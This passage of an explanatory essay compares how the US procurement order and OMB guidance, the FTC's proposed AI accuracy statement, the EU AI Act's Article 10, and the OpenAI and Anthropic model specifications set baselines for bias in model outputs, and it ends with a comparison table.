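The baseline for invented people is much less clear. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which implies that an unmanipulated output exists. But the proportions of each race and sex in a model's outputs depend on its later training and on how the program picks words, so no version is obviously the unmanipulated one. Returning to the pretrained model would mean adopting the text baseline, and the order doesn't specify whether that is the aim.

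The neutrality principle also treats deliberate corrections more strictly than inherited patterns, because it applies to judgments that developers encode intentionally. A developer who never checked whether a model makes every manager a man has not intentionally encoded anything. But the order also lists discrimination by race or sex as an objectionable practice, so a correction like Karvonen and Marks's, which stopped models from favouring Black and female applicants, seems to fit the order well.

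The Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The office exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable.

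The guidance relies mostly on disclosure. Every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for the system prompt, bias test results, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. These requirements set no passing score, so an agency that learned a model blames men more than women for the same conduct would still have to decide whether that violates neutrality.

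Other parts of the government have gone into more detail. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on applying the guidance to its own purchases. In March, the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, drafted a standard contract clause that again named DEI as a dogma that models may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that a June draft would require contractors to ensure compliance, not just make "commercial efforts" to do so. The clause was then still a proposal, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported.

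The order is framed as a purchasing decision, since it covers only what the government buys and states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate private models. The Brennan Center (2025) replied that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Both could be right, because a large customer can influence a product that everyone else also uses.

### Correction as a possible deception

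A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to go beyond government purchases. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns any company that markets AI, and applies the existing ban on deceptive business practices. The commission's argument, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it, runs as follows:

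1. AI companies have led customers to expect outputs that pursue the customer's own goals as accurately as the technology allows.
2. A company that secretly steers outputs toward another goal defeats that expectation.
3. Therefore, secret steering can be deceptive, even if a state law prompted it.

The commission's example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary errors don't count. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a disclosure buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

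The standard here is what a reasonable customer expects, rather than the state of the world or the training text. For questions of fact, customers usually expect the truth. For a story about a nurse, they may have no shared expectation, as the near tie among Barve and colleagues' participants suggests.

The commission's main target is Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The commission argues that a developer who could be liable for unequal results may quietly alter accurate outputs. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the commission falsely treats every attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers.)

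Each side is right about some cases. If a developer secretly equalised selection rates between two groups, an employer could interview many people who are unsuitable by its own measure, and would have reason to feel deceived. But if the program had been marking applicants down for their names, a correction would make it more accurate. If the employer's measure underrates one group, nobody can tell from the measured accuracy alone which of these cases applies.

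Other critics object to the government's role. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its co-signers argue that the statement would violate the right to free speech by making the commission the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. The ACLU (2026) points out that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. In comments published by TechFreedom, a technology policy group, Sayyed (2026) defended part of the proposal, agreeing that the law on deception has no exemption for AI. Arnold & Porter expect the commission to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment.

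The proposal was open for comment until July 31, 2026, and the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would be guidance on how the commission interprets an existing law, and courts could reject that interpretation.

### The European duty to look for bias

The EU's AI Act sets rules on bias in the data for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and lending. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

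Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's intended purpose, as Davenport (2025) quotes it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. This sets a world baseline, meaning a match with the world as it is, for a system's data but not for its output. If 16% of engineers are women, a data set in which 16% are women could be representative, and a program trained on it could still copy employers who passed women over. The separate duty to mitigate bias is meant to cover such cases.

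Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify which measure of fairness a system must meet, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between equal error rates across groups and scores that mean the same thing for each group. But it requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This is close to what Friedler and colleagues asked for, because an employer who writes down that past performance reviews measure ability has stated a belief that others can challenge.

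Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, as White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Sentra, 2026). Sentra, a data security company, says this changes the timetable but not the substance of Article 10.

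The amendments also make it easier to look for bias. To check whether a hiring program rejects suitable applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from others, a developer has to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law generally protects. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains that the amendments widen the legal basis for using such data when it is "strictly necessary" to detect and mitigate bias. Some applicants may reasonably object, since a record of their ethnicity could be misused.

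A company can probably meet both EU and US requirements. But if it adjusts a hiring model for European customers, it might have to tell an American agency about the change, because the 2025 guidance lets agencies ask about such changes.

### What developers publish

Developers have also written their own standards. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly and give more weight to those with better evidence. When making decisions, they should apply the same standards to similar cases, ignore irrelevant details and not discriminate on protected traits unless the law requires it. This amounts to a world baseline for facts and roughly the name-swap standard for decisions.

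In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the facts plainly, even if some people don't welcome them. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it wants it to. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, the danger that Tao and colleagues' results point to.

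Both companies separate established facts from contested questions, but people disagree about which is which. It is a fact that most nurses are women, but the reasons are partly contested. The American order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts of an ideology, while many social scientists use both terms in ordinary research. A model can report the evidence for competing explanations, but someone has to decide how much evidence settles a question.

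These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models sometimes behave differently. GPT-5.4 blamed men more than women in Si and colleagues' tests, although the Model Spec calls for the same standards in similar cases. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations in stories in ten languages. Neuman's criticism also applies to the rules, since balance and professional reticence are values too, and some people would rather have a chatbot that argues for justice as they see it. But the rules are public, so anyone can point out where a model departs from them.

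The table compares the documents on three kinds of output. Several entries are inferences from general wording.

| Document | Factual answers | Invented characters | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement order | Match the world and the historical record | No figure, but no "manipulation" of race or sex | No discrimination by race or sex |
| FTC proposal | Match what users ask for or expect | Depends on what users expect | No undisclosed changes to accurate outputs |
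| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Not covered | Not covered | Representative data, and measures against prohibited discrimination |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Match the evidence | No figure | Same standards for similar cases |
| Anthropic's constitution | Match the evidence | No figure | No illegal discrimination against users |

The documents largely agree about facts, and all oppose some forms of discrimination. None sets a target for invented characters, where the choice of baseline matters most. Developers therefore choose the baseline themselves, often without saying so.

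Publishing the choice would help developers comply with some of these rules more than others. The American order lets a seller meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its specifications, so a public document like the Model Spec could help a company that sells to the government. The FTC might not accept it as disclosure to consumers, because most people who ask a chatbot for a story have never read it.
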